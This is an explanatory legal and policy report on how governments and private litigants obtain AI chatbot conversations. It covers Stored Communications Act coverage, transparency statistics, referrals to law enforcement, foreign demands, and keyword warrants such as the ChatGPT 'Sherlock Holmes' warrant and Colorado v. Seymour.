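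The ban on disclosing content has conditions that cause most of the difficulty for chatbots. An electronic communication service must keep a message secret only while it is in "electronic storage", which covers temporary storage on the way to the recipient and storage "for purposes of backup protection". For a remote computing service, section 2702 of the U.S. Code protects content that the company holds "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the customer, provided the customer has not authorised the company to access the content to provide other services.

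### What process opens what data

Under section 2703, police need a warrant for a message that has been in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For anything older, a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order is enough if they notify the customer, and they can often delay the notice. Congress chose this cutoff in 1986 because it assumed that people who left messages on a server for six months had abandoned them. The weaker rule for older messages also applies to content held by a remote computing service, whatever its age. Some lawyers also read the Act as dropping the warrant requirement once the customer has opened a message.

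| Data | What the 1986 text requires | What police generally need now |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login times | Subpoena | Subpoena |
| Other account records | Section 2703(d) order | The same, but a warrant for phone location records |
| Content in electronic storage for 180 days or less | Warrant | Warrant |
| Older content, or content held by a remote computing service | Subpoena or section 2703(d) order, with notice to the customer | Warrant |

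The bottom row changed because of Warshak, the 2010 email case, which held the Act unconstitutional where it allows police to read email without a warrant. The ruling binds courts in only four states, but Pfefferkorn says technology companies have required warrants as standard practice since then. McCutcheon (2024), in the Harvard National Security Journal, calls the 180-day clause "impractical at best and unconstitutional at worst", arguing in part that Carpenter effectively overturned the third-party doctrine. That goes too far, since the Supreme Court left Miller and Smith standing in Chatrie two years later, but Warshak's reasoning is enough to support the case against the clause.

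Congress has never repealed the Act's old wording, so it matters how the Act classifies OpenAI's service. If a judge decided that ChatGPT was only a remote computing service, the Act's text would let the detective read Maya's chat the next morning with a subpoena and notice to her. She would then have to rely on the Constitution or OpenAI's policy to require a warrant.

### Is a question to a machine a communication?

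Unlike an email, a message to ChatGPT has no human recipient. Pell and Salgado argue that the Act doesn't require one. The statutory definition of an electronic communication supports them, since it covers transfers of writing, images and data without mentioning who receives them. So does Pfefferkorn's point that judges have long treated visits to websites as communications.

Colorado Lawyer also cites a weaker precedent, a lawsuit by Google users against the company for passing their search queries to other websites. The article takes the eventual settlement as recognition that the Act protects queries. But a settlement doesn't decide what the law means, and in 2019 the Supreme Court sent the case, Frank v. Gaos, back to the lower courts without ruling on the Act.

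A line of cases also goes against coverage. JetBlue gave passengers' details to a military contractor in 2002, and the passengers sued under the Act. In 2005 a federal judge in New York ruled that an airline with a website is not an electronic communication service. The passengers' internet providers gave them the ability to send messages, and JetBlue was only the party they communicated with. The government could argue the same about OpenAI, since Maya's phone company carried her question and OpenAI received it. But JetBlue used messages to sell flights, whereas OpenAI sells the exchange of messages itself. An assistant meets the definition of an electronic communication service far more easily when it lets several people write in one conversation or sends an email for its user.

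Even then, Maya's saved chat has to be in electronic storage. It is no longer in transit, so her lawyers would have to argue that it is a backup. Pell and Salgado report that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and the Fourth Circuit have both counted data as backup storage when a provider keeps it so the user can return to it. South Carolina's supreme court took a narrower view of opened emails in 2012. In the Ninth Circuit, though, once a judge accepts that ChatGPT is a communication service, the Act fairly directly requires a warrant for Maya's recent chat.

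### Is answering a prompt "processing"?

The definition of a remote computing service fits an assistant more naturally. Maya sends text and a photo to a distant computer, which processes them and returns a result, and the company stores both for her. Section 2702 protects what the customer sends and also material "created by means of computer processing" of it, which fairly describes ChatGPT's replies. Congress wrote the statute in 1986 without chatbots in mind, but its wording is broad enough to include them.

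A court could still read the words narrowly. The hospital that sent its records away in 1986 wanted its own data sorted or stored. Maya wanted advice, which people buy from professionals, and the computing was only the means of producing it. The JetBlue judge rejected this category as well, because the airline did not offer computer processing to the public. OpenAI does, so the case helps the government less on this category than on the communication one.

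The panellists whose views Perkins Coie published thought many chatbots probably belong in both categories, but accepted that the outdated definitions could persuade a court otherwise. Federal agents have behaved as if the Act applies. In 2025, Homeland Security investigators cited section 2703 in their affidavit for a warrant to OpenAI, without saying which category OpenAI fell into. Pfefferkorn treats the citation as close to a concession that the Act applies, but admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. That explanation seems at least as likely, and no court would hold the Justice Department to the agent's wording.

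### Is the company the intended recipient?

The consent exception could also leave the ban on disclosure with little effect. If OpenAI is the intended recipient of Maya's question and the author of the reply, it could consent to disclosing the entire conversation. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, an overview of the statute and proposals to reform it, says that the Act does not limit the government when it seeks records from someone who took part in the communication.

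The website cases support arguments on both sides of this question. In 2015 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, considered a suit over Google's tracking of web users. It held that Google was the intended recipient of requests that people's browsers sent to its servers, and that federal wiretap law therefore didn't stop the company from collecting them. A judge who relies on these cases to find that Maya sent a communication may also find that she sent it to OpenAI.

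The best answer comes from Section 2702's rule for remote computing services, which protects content that the company received "from" a customer and holds "on behalf of" that customer. A storage company is literally the recipient of every file its customers upload. If that were enough to let it consent on their behalf, the protection would disappear for all cloud storage, which can't be what Congress meant. So the exception has to refer to someone the customer was addressing through the service. It is still hard to say whether Maya was addressing OpenAI or using its software, as it is under Chatrie, but the Act's wording supports her more than the Constitution does.

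Even if OpenAI could consent to disclosing the chat, the detective couldn't use this exception to force it to do so, because the exceptions in section 2702 allow a company to disclose communications but don't require it to.

### Training, advertising and the Pina case

Several features of ChatGPT are hard to reconcile with the word "solely". OpenAI trains on personal accounts by default, scans chats for abuse and has begun to sell advertising. The main ruling on such uses comes from a San Diego case in which prosecutors charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother Samuel. Pina's lawyers subpoenaed Snap and Meta for two years of Samuel's messages, hoping to show that Samuel was violent and that Pina had acted in self-defence. The companies objected that the Act forbade them to comply. Prosecutors could have sought a warrant but chose not to.

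In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled for Pina, holding that the companies' "ability to access and use their customers' information" took them outside the Act. That reasoning would also exclude OpenAI and nearly every free online service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital-rights group, asked the state's supreme court to intervene, arguing that the decision broke with almost 40 years of precedent (EFF and CDT, 2024).

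Pell and Salgado's critique is the most detailed. Salgado was Google's director of law enforcement and information security for 13 years, so he knows the practice well and has worked for one side of the dispute. They make a strong point about email-type services, which is that nothing in the definition of electronic storage prevents a backup from also serving another purpose. They also argue that scanning content to choose advertisements or find malware is itself a form of processing.

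Their reading of the "solely" clause is less convincing. They take its final words, about access for other services, to mean that the strict condition applies only where the customer has not allowed such access. A user who let the company do more with her data would then be better protected. It is more natural to read the clause as setting two requirements and to argue about what counts as another service. In 2008 a federal judge in New York took roughly that approach to YouTube, treating its right to view and remove private videos as part of the storage service.

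Training is harder to fit within the Act than scanning, because it uses Maya's words to build a product for other people. OpenAI can reply that the Act refers to accessing content to provide other *services*, and that improving the model she uses isn't a separate service. A court could accept either argument. If training does matter, the law will give more protection to users who have opted out than to those who haven't, and the most to business customers, whose chats OpenAI doesn't train on by default.

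The California Supreme Court agreed to review the Pina decision in September 2024. Two years later, it had not sent the letter that precedes oral argument, according to *The court's docket still has some old undecided cases* (2026), a post on At the Lectern, a blog by a law firm that filed a brief in the case. Until the Supreme Court rules, other California courts may follow the Court of Appeal but don't have to.

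### What follows if the Act does not apply

Without the Act, the detective could subpoena the whole conversation, and only the Fourth Amendment could prevent it. That protection may be enough. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* stresses that the Chatrie majority did not confine its analysis to location data. But OpenAI or Maya would have to win that argument in court, while under the Act a company can cite the statute.

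The Constitution doesn't stop a company from voluntarily disclosing conversations. Without the Act, OpenAI could give them to the police even when there is no emergency, or sell them to a data broker, from which any agency could buy them. Its published promises and some state privacy laws would restrain it, but it can rewrite its promises, and state laws vary. The Act's limits on voluntary disclosure are the largest practical difference it makes, and the warrant view alone can't replace them.

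Civil litigants would also gain if the Act didn't cover AI assistants. Courts have found no exception in section 2702 for civil lawsuits, and in the YouTube case the judge refused to make the company give its opponent, Viacom, users' private videos. Without that protection, a husband in a divorce could subpoena OpenAI for his wife's chats. OpenAI (2026) publishes instructions for serving such subpoenas and says it will notify users where possible and may object if the litigant hasn't first tried to get the data from the other party. The instructions don't mention the Act, so the company can still argue later that it applies. Justice Fischer quashed the subpoena for John Recchio's ChatGPT records because they were work product, an argument most users won't have.

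The Act has never protected people from requests made to them directly. In Flagg v. City of Detroit (2008), a federal judge held that the city had to authorise the release of text messages stored by its pager company. An article in Colorado Lawyer predicts that courts will treat chat histories the same way, because users can log in and download them. The wife in the divorce would have to produce relevant chats whether or not the Act covers them, but she would see the request and could contest it.

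Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for 20 million de-identified chats in the newspapers' copyright case. He reasoned that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, unlike people whose phone calls were wiretapped, the National Law Review reported. If the Stored Communications Act covered ChatGPT, such an order would be hard to reconcile with the YouTube ruling.

Criminal defendants have strong reason to want courts to read the Act narrowly. In an Oregon case that the state's supreme court heard in May 2026, a man claiming self-defence sought Instagram messages from Meta. According to Courthouse News, the trial court held that the Act barred his request but would not have barred the same request from the state. Defence lawyers argue more broadly in NACDL's *Snap v. Pina* (2025) that Congress did not silently create an absolute privilege for technology companies.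 If Maya's friend needed her chat to show that she had taken the pills without asking him, he would have the same problem as the Oregon defendant.

Coverage also has a drawback for users that privacy advocates seldom mention. Pervaiz (2026), in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, notes that the Act's two definitions help determine which companies fall under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The definitions also help determine which companies fall under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires them to produce data wherever they store it. A ruling that OpenAI is covered would protect Maya from a subpoena, but it would also strengthen the government's claim to the chats of users overseas.

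### Proposals in Congress

Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, propose replacing the rules about age and storage with a single warrant requirement for all content. They would also define "processing services" to suit modern systems, which suggests that even strong supporters of coverage don't want to depend on the present wording. Users would get notice, and criminal defendants would get a narrow route to evidence that might clear them. Courts could exclude evidence that police obtained in breach of certain rules, which the Act doesn't now provide for. For chatbots the definition matters most, because a better warrant rule wouldn't help Maya if a judge decided that the Act didn't cover OpenAI.

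Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), by the same two lawyers, describes other proposals. David Kris would let customers name a trusted person for the provider to notify when a court has barred it from telling the customer. If there were an AI privilege, that person could claim it for a user who didn't know about the demand. Jennifer Daskal would require the government to approach a business before going to its provider for the business's data, unless the business was under suspicion. This is already the Justice Department's written policy.

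Legislators have introduced bills to update the 1986 law in every Congress for the past 15 years. The Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for content of any age, came closest to passing. The House approved it 419 to 0 in 2016, but the Senate never voted on it.

The People-First Chatbot Act, a current bill, would regulate chatbots by name, so judges would not have to decide whether a prompt resembles an email under the old definitions. S. 4082, a Senate bill, would add protections when officials search material collected under section 702 for Americans' communications, and would limit the use of that material against Americans in court. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

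## How often governments ask, and what they get

Courts may take years to decide whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Meanwhile, police are sending demands, and AI companies are answering them under their own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publish half-yearly counts of these demands, which are small but rising fast.

### The published figures

The numbers in brackets in the table show how many requests led the company to disclose data. The table leaves out OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists only the requests the company received.

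| Company and period | Requests for account data (non-content) | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

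In two years, requests to OpenAI for content grew about eighteenfold and requests for account data about twenty-one-fold. ChatGPT's growth accounts for much of the early rise. In August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the app had four times as many weekly users as a year before, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). Requests for account data also grew about fourfold from the second half of 2024 to the second half of 2025, while requests for content grew nearly sixfold.

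In the first half of 2026, requests for account data nearly tripled and requests for content nearly doubled compared with the previous six months. ChatGPT's audience grew far more slowly, so user growth can't explain the increase. Investigators have probably learned that the records exist and how to ask for them. The public learned about these requests later than the police did. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data in October 2025, but OpenAI had already disclosed content in response to 16 requests in 2024.

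Few users are affected so far. Christakis writes that hundreds of millions of people confide in chatbots. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts, fewer than one for every million of those people. Disclosure is more likely for someone like Maya, whose conversation bears on a crime that a detective is already investigating.

### What the disclosure rates mean

In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content (83 per cent) and 65 per cent of requests for account data. One likely reason the more intrusive requests succeeded more often is that a judge has already reviewed a warrant for content, whereas an agency can often write its own subpoena for account data.

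OpenAI doesn't explain the outcome of the other 17 per cent of content requests. It may have objected, or it may have found no matching account. In its instructions for civil litigants, OpenAI warns that it may be unable to identify an account from a name, IP address or phone number alone, and investigators often start with these details.

OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. The figures don't show whether it was turning away officers who wanted to avoid a judge or people trying to find someone in danger. It received another 28 emergency requests in the next six months.

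In late 2025, the 62 successful content requests exposed 84 accounts. If OpenAI counts an account each time it discloses one, no single request can have exposed more than 23. One of those requests could still have made OpenAI search everyone's chats, if the search turned up only a few matches.

Anthropic supplied data for both content requests it received in late 2025, and for seven of the 20 requests for account data. That 35 per cent is about half OpenAI's rate, but 20 requests are too few to show that Anthropic resists more. Anthropic's transparency hub, updated in July (Anthropic, 2026), has figures on banned accounts and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but its latest report on government requests covers late 2025.

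The larger technology companies publish more data but reveal less about chatbots. Google's *Global requests for user information* gives the number of government requests, and the number of accounts they cover, every six months. Google breaks the totals down by country and type of legal process and lists business cloud customers separately, according to *Google User Data Requests*, an independent compilation of the data. A demand for someone's Gemini chats would therefore be counted in the same total as a demand for their Gmail. Microsoft and Meta also publish company-wide totals, which don't show how often police ask for Copilot or Meta AI conversations.

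### What the counts leave out

Far more information reaches the police through the companies' own reports than through legal demands. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 794 government requests of all kinds and sent NCMEC 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. OpenAI says these reports may contain information about the user as well as the illegal material, but its count of government requests does not include them. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Software matched 12,614 of those to known images, and a classifier flagged another 2,018 as probable new ones.

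Referrals about violence are also missing from the counts. OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 to law enforcement between July and September. At that pace, over six months it would volunteer well over twice as many conversations as the police requested by legal demand in the first half of the year. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many involved a threat to a particular person, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

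Some referrals concern real danger. In Palm Beach County, Florida, OpenAI told the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police identified the woman and found that the user, Darren Zhou, had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). But OpenAI would naturally choose its successes as examples, so we can't judge the other 200 referrals from this case.

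OpenAI has promised a community safety report every six months, and the first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to counting referrals by country or to publishing how many chats its software ends automatically. Readers will not be able to judge whether its threshold for referrals is too low unless it publishes how many turned out to be mistaken.

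Preservation requests, which ask a company to set aside data that an agency may later demand, are another gap in the published figures. Anthropic counted seven in late 2025, covering 29 accounts. It received content requests for only eight accounts in the same period, though agencies may have demanded more of the preserved data later. OpenAI doesn't publish a figure. Google does, and its *Requests for User Information FAQs* explains that if an agency returns with a legal order for the preserved data, the company counts the disclosure under that order.

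Other companies' reports show what else OpenAI could publish. Apple reports requests from private parties as well as governments, which gives some idea of how often litigants ask for data. Oracle (2026) separates administrative subpoenas from grand jury subpoenas, while OpenAI puts every kind of non-content demand in one row. OpenAI also doesn't report how many demands came with an order forbidding it to tell the user, or how many sought data on everyone who met some description. EFF (2025) has asked AI companies to publish the second figure.

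National security figures are the least informative. Anthropic reports them once a year, after a one-year delay, which allows it to use a narrower range than OpenAI's 0 to 249. For 2024, it reported 0 to 99 demands targeting 0 to 99 accounts. Both companies' ranges include zero, so they don't show whether intelligence agencies have requested any chats.

### How the companies' rules differ

OpenAI promises to require a warrant for content. Anthropic gives a search warrant as an example of a demand that may request content, which describes the law but doesn't promise to insist on a warrant. EFF says OpenAI explicitly acknowledges the requirement and thinks Anthropic "could stand to be more precise". In practice the difference may be small, because Anthropic also says it rejects demands that are overly broad, vague or legally deficient.

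Both companies normally tell users about a demand. If a gag order prevents this, OpenAI tells the user when the order expires. It may also withhold notice when telling the user would be counterproductive, such as when someone has hijacked the account and would read the warning. OpenAI may tell users about preservation requests "when circumstances warrant", which would give Maya an early sign that someone was interested in her account.

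Under a California law, AB 1242, Google asks state law enforcement officials to attest that their requests don't relate to certain abortion investigations, according to its *Requests for User Information*. This helps someone who asked Gemini about abortion pills, but it relies on the officer telling the truth, which Google can't easily check.

### Contesting a subpoena

A subpoena for account data can matter more than one for content when an agency already has the conversation and wants to identify the user. For example, someone might post a ChatGPT conversation online under a pseudonym, and an official who dislikes it could ask OpenAI for the person's name.

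Federal agencies have tried to make social media companies identify account holders. In 2017 Customs and Border Protection used a statute about records of imported goods to demand that Twitter identify the person behind an account that criticised immigration policy. Twitter sued, and the agency withdrew the demand the next day. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security sent Meta administrative subpoenas for the identity of whoever ran Montco Community Watch, whose accounts posted about immigration enforcement in a Pennsylvania county. Meta told the account holder, who challenged the subpoenas with help from the ACLU, and the department withdrew them in January 2026. OpenAI holds the same kinds of account data as Twitter and Meta.

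If a company refuses to comply with an administrative subpoena, the agency usually has to ask a judge to enforce it. The company or the user can also go to court first and ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, and users often do this under a pseudonym. They can argue that Congress never gave the agency power to demand such records, that the records aren't relevant to a proper investigation, or that the agency is trying to identify an anonymous speaker whose speech is lawful.

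Agencies tend to withdraw a challenged demand before a judge rules on it, as the FBI did with the Connecticut librarians. That protects the user who objected, but the agency can still send the same kind of subpoena about someone else.

A subpoena doesn't by itself stop a company from telling its customer, so the government normally needs a gag order to keep the request secret. Under section 2705 of the Stored Communications Act, a judge can forbid a provider to notify the user if notice would probably endanger someone, help a suspect flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. Microsoft sued the Justice Department over these orders in 2016, saying it had received about 2,600 in 18 months and that more than two-thirds had no end date. The department then told prosecutors to seek orders of a year or less in most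 cases, and Microsoft dropped the suit.

The dispute over what the Act covers also affects the gag power, because Section 2705 applies only to electronic communication services and remote computing services. If ChatGPT is neither, prosecutors would need another legal basis to bar OpenAI from disclosing a subpoena. The government's argument that a subpoena is enough for Maya's chat would therefore make it harder to hide the subpoena from her.

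Warrants are harder to contest than subpoenas. Police normally search before the person can object, leaving her to challenge the search later if prosecutors use the evidence. When a warrant goes to a technology company, the company does the searching, so there is a short time to object first. Facebook tried this in 2013, when Manhattan prosecutors investigating disability fraud obtained warrants for 381 accounts and barred the company from telling the users. The trial judge refused to cancel the warrants, Facebook handed over the data, and in 2017 New York's highest court held that the company had no right to appeal. Kim, the defendant whose ChatGPT records Manhattan prosecutors wanted, at least persuaded a federal judge to pause the warrant while she considered his objections.

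### Reading the chats on the phone

Police can often get chatbot conversations without requesting them from the provider. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* describes a review that found chatbot transcripts cited in the public record of a dozen court cases over two years. Many of the transcripts came from users' devices, and in a handful of cases the AI company had reported the conversation on its own initiative. TechSpot notes that the total is probably higher because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. OpenAI's figures support this, since it disclosed content in response to 72 requests in only two of the half-years that the review roughly covered.

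The Missouri vandalism suspect agreed to a phone search, and a Michigan defendant's lawyer volunteered a search of his client's devices to show that the client had nothing to hide. Neither search would appear in a company's transparency report.

Consent removes nearly every protection that the warrant view provides. An officer with consent doesn't need probable cause and doesn't have to name the conversations he is looking for. Under Schneckloth v. Bustamonte (1973), he doesn't have to tell the person that she may refuse. She can limit her consent to a particular app or date, or withdraw it partway through, but few people are likely to think of doing either with a police officer beside them.

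The search can also reach data stored outside the phone. Someone logged in to ChatGPT can open her account's history on any device, including conversations she typed on a computer years ago. An officer scrolling through the app may be reading chats from OpenAI's servers. In Riley, the 2014 case on phone searches, the government conceded that its power to search someone it had arrested did not extend to files stored remotely. A person who hands over an unlocked phone and agrees to a search may not realise that she is also giving the officer access to her whole chat history.

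Police will depend more on phones as providers give up the ability to read conversations. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it can't read what users say to Meta AI. Christakis, who had proposed something similar, calls it the first mass-market case of confidentiality "enforced by design rather than by promise". To get one of those chats, police will have to look on the user's phone.

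### Lawsuits between private parties

In civil cases, the other side can get chats without probable cause or any suspicion of a crime, because each party must hand over relevant material, which often includes chat histories. A teenager identified in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their products had harmed his mental health. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one conversation, he had asked what his father meant by a remark about getting a million-dollar settlement and whether that would make him happy. He settled with three of the companies and dropped his claim against Meta. His lawyer told reporters that the messages had not affected the outcome.

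Unlike R.K.C., who chose to sue, the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep for its copyright dispute had not brought the case. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's order of 13 May 2025 applied even to users who had pressed delete or chosen temporary chats. It had the same effect on an entire user base as a preservation request has on a single account, but its purpose was to protect the publishers' evidence rather than to help the police.

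Warren (2025), a lawyer, argues in *The Surveillance State* that the court's order was unconstitutional. He worries that a court creates an archive for one purpose and prosecutors then subpoena it as ordinary business records. He considers the order itself a seizure, since a court is part of the government and the order stopped users from deleting their words. Judge Wang had rejected the comparison with mass surveillance, noting that courts are not law enforcement agencies.

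Warren's claim about seizure is hard to reconcile with ordinary practice. Courts routinely require companies to keep relevant records during a lawsuit, including records about their customers, and few people would call each of those orders a seizure from every customer. His worry about later access is more persuasive. Whatever the court intended, investigators with a warrant for one person's account could have obtained chats that OpenAI would otherwise have erased. After Chatrie, investigators would find it harder to argue that a subpoena was enough, because the Supreme Court gave little weight to who held the location records in that case.

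The publishers then asked for the conversations themselves. In December 2025 the court granted them the 20 million de-identified chats, and within three months the demand had grown to 108 million, according to Christakis. OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts to governments in the second half of that year. The figures measure different things, because the government requests named people, while the publishers wanted to see how ChatGPT used their articles. But a publisher's expert may read a stranger's conversation that a prosecutor would have needed a warrant to obtain. How private that conversation remains depends on how well OpenAI removed the identifying details and on the court's restrictions, because OpenAI's promises to its users don't bind the publishers' lawyers.

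### Demands from other countries

OpenAI Ireland serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and an American OpenAI company serves most others, including those in Britain. OpenAI's rules for the Irish company are stricter in one respect. Irish police need an order authorised by a judge even to get a user's name, which American police can get with a subpoena.

A foreign police force that wants a user's data from OpenAI, an American company, has two main routes. It can have its own government ask the US government to obtain the data under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which can take months because an American judge has to approve a warrant for content. Or it can send its demand directly to OpenAI, which may comply if the demand would be valid and binding on a company in that country and complying is consistent with US law and international human rights standards.

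The condition about US law matters most. If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, it generally bars OpenAI from giving a conversation to foreign police in response to a foreign order. The main exceptions are emergencies and countries that have a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. If the Act does not cover ChatGPT, OpenAI's own policy would be the main limit.

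Referrals can cross borders without a foreign demand. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held the man for 54 days, then released him in August 2026 with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. Rijo reports that the man's lawyer denies he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, this is a serious flaw, because the replies may show whether he was planning something or the chatbot was leading him on. OpenAI's figures on requests don't identify the countries involved, so they can't show how common cross-border referrals are.

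The European Union now has a faster route of its own. Under its e-evidence regulation, which took effect on 18 August 2026, a judge in one member state can order a provider in another to produce a user's messages within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be one of certain listed crimes. A prosecutor can order basic subscriber details without a judge, for any offence. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

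The new regulation differs from OpenAI's rules in two ways that matter to users. OpenAI Ireland's policy, which dates from January 2026, generally requires police from other countries to go through diplomatic channels, but under the regulation a French judge can write to the company directly. The regulation also makes the authority that issued the order responsible for informing the user and lets it delay doing so, whereas OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses anything.

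European courts may have to decide whether the regulation applies to ChatGPT. The regulation covers services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is "a defining component" of the service. ChatGPT keeps a history that people return to, which supports coverage, but most people use it to get answers, so storage may not be a defining component. OpenAI could dispute its status in Europe, as it might in the United States.

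## Searches for an unknown person by what they typed

Most demands to an AI company start with an account, but sometimes police know only what someone typed. A reverse warrant orders a company to identify the users who match certain details. Geofence warrants, such as the one in Chatrie, specify a place and a time, while keyword warrants specify search terms. People who agree that police need a warrant for chat logs still disagree about whether a judge may issue one that names a phrase instead of a person.

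### The Sherlock Holmes warrant

In 2025 Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, was trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. Agents knew him only by an online username, according to the Congressional Research Service. While chatting with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the replies, which were unrelated to the crimes. He had asked "what would happen if sherlock holmes met q from star trek?" Another exchange involved a 200,000-word poem, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. heise online's *Precedent* adds that ChatGPT gave him verses in "Trump style" about loving the song "Y.M.C.A."

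In September the agents obtained a warrant that described the ChatGPT user by these exchanges. The warrant included the Sherlock Holmes question, the approximate date he typed it (18 April 2025) and ChatGPT's replies. It ordered OpenAI to disclose his names, login credentials, session histories, IP addresses and other identifying details for April 2025. According to press reports, the agents also sought his payment details and his other conversations.

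OpenAI sent an Excel spreadsheet. Its contents are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it included any conversations. Agents later arrested a suspect. According to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, the government had already identified him by other means.

Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thinks this warrant was properly limited. The agents had ample evidence that the person who typed the question ran the sites, because he had told them about it. They were looking for one account, and two long replies made a false match very unlikely. A long reply identifies someone better than a prompt does, since two people may ask the same question but ChatGPT rarely writes the same long answer twice. A warrant for everyone who had asked about Sherlock Holmes would have identified many people whom the agents had no reason to suspect.

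Stanford CIS notes that it was still a different kind of demand from the FBI's warrant for a suspect's Grok prompts, where the FBI already knew whose account it wanted. OpenAI's policy at the time required a request to "unambiguously identify" the account, and a description that fits only one account arguably does that. Pfefferkorn asks what OpenAI would do with a description that fits many accounts, and how far back it can search everyone's chats for a phrase. OpenAI has not publicly answered either question.

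### How many people match

Suppose someone poisons a man with an uncommon plant toxin. Police have no suspect, but they think the poisoner asked an AI assistant about the toxin first. The assistant has 1.2 billion users, and one in ten million of them, or 120 people, asked about the toxin in the past year. If the poisoner is among them, each has a 1 in 120 chance of being the poisoner. The other 119 might be botanists, crime novelists and people whose dogs ate a garden plant.

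A more detailed warrant matches fewer users. The table assumes that the innocent questions are spread evenly over the year and among users, that 10 million users live in the region where the man died, and that one in 40 of the people who asked used the same words as the poisoner.

| What the warrant specifies | Innocent accounts that match | Chance that a matching account is the poisoner's |
|---|---|---|
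| The toxin, any time in the past year | 119 | 1 in 120 |
| The toxin, in the 15 days before the death | About 5 | About 1 in 6 |
| The toxin, in the poisoner's exact words | About 3 | About 1 in 4 |
| The toxin, from the region where the man died | About 1 | About 1 in 2 |
| The toxin, from that region, in those 15 days | Usually none | High |

A search by date and place together would turn up an innocent person only about once in 25 tries. But every figure in the last column depends on the poisoner having typed the question, and narrowing the search doesn't show that he did. If he learned about the toxin from a book, every match is innocent, and a narrow search may still return a single person who looks guilty. Suppose police run 250 searches as narrow as the one in the last row, and the culprit typed the phrase in only one case in ten. They would find 25 culprits and about ten innocent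 people, so more than a quarter of the matches would be wrong.

People who look up a house mostly live near it, so limiting a search to the region rules out fewer innocent people than the table suggests.

### A burned house in Denver

The leading case on searches by phrase is the Colorado Supreme Court's *Colorado v. Seymour* (2023). It arose from a fire that killed five people in a Denver house in August 2020. A neighbour's camera had recorded three masked figures, apparently carrying a petrol can. Police spent two months on the case and obtained at least 23 warrants without finding a suspect. They then guessed that the arsonists had looked up the address.

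A judge approved a warrant ordering Google to identify everyone who had searched for any of nine versions of the address in the 15 days before the fire. Google refused because its policy was to provide an anonymised list first and names only after a further court order. It also refused a second warrant, which covered users' locations. The third warrant covered anonymous device identifiers and IP addresses, and Google returned 61 searches by eight accounts, five of which had Colorado IP addresses. Police got the names with another warrant, ruled out a relative of the victims and one other person, and charged the remaining three, including Gavin Seymour, with murder.

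Three of the eight matches therefore led to murder charges, a much higher rate than 1 in 120. Few people look up a private house, and the 15-day limit excluded everyone who searched for the address after seeing the fire on the news.

Seymour asked the court to exclude the evidence. The majority accepted that the state constitution protected his search history, and that copying it was a seizure under the federal Constitution too. But it held that the warrant was specific enough, even under the "scrupulous exactitude" that courts require for expressive material, because a computer had looked for one address and no person had seen anything else.

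The harder question was whether police needed probable cause for each account holder. In an earlier case, Colorado officers had searched about 5,000 clients' files at a tax preparer's office, expecting to find identity fraud somewhere among them. The court ruled that they needed grounds to suspect each client. The *Seymour* majority thought Google's automated search was less intrusive, but did not decide whether the same rule applied. It assumed the warrant was defective and admitted the evidence anyway, because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. It said its ruling "neither condones nor condemns" such warrants in future.

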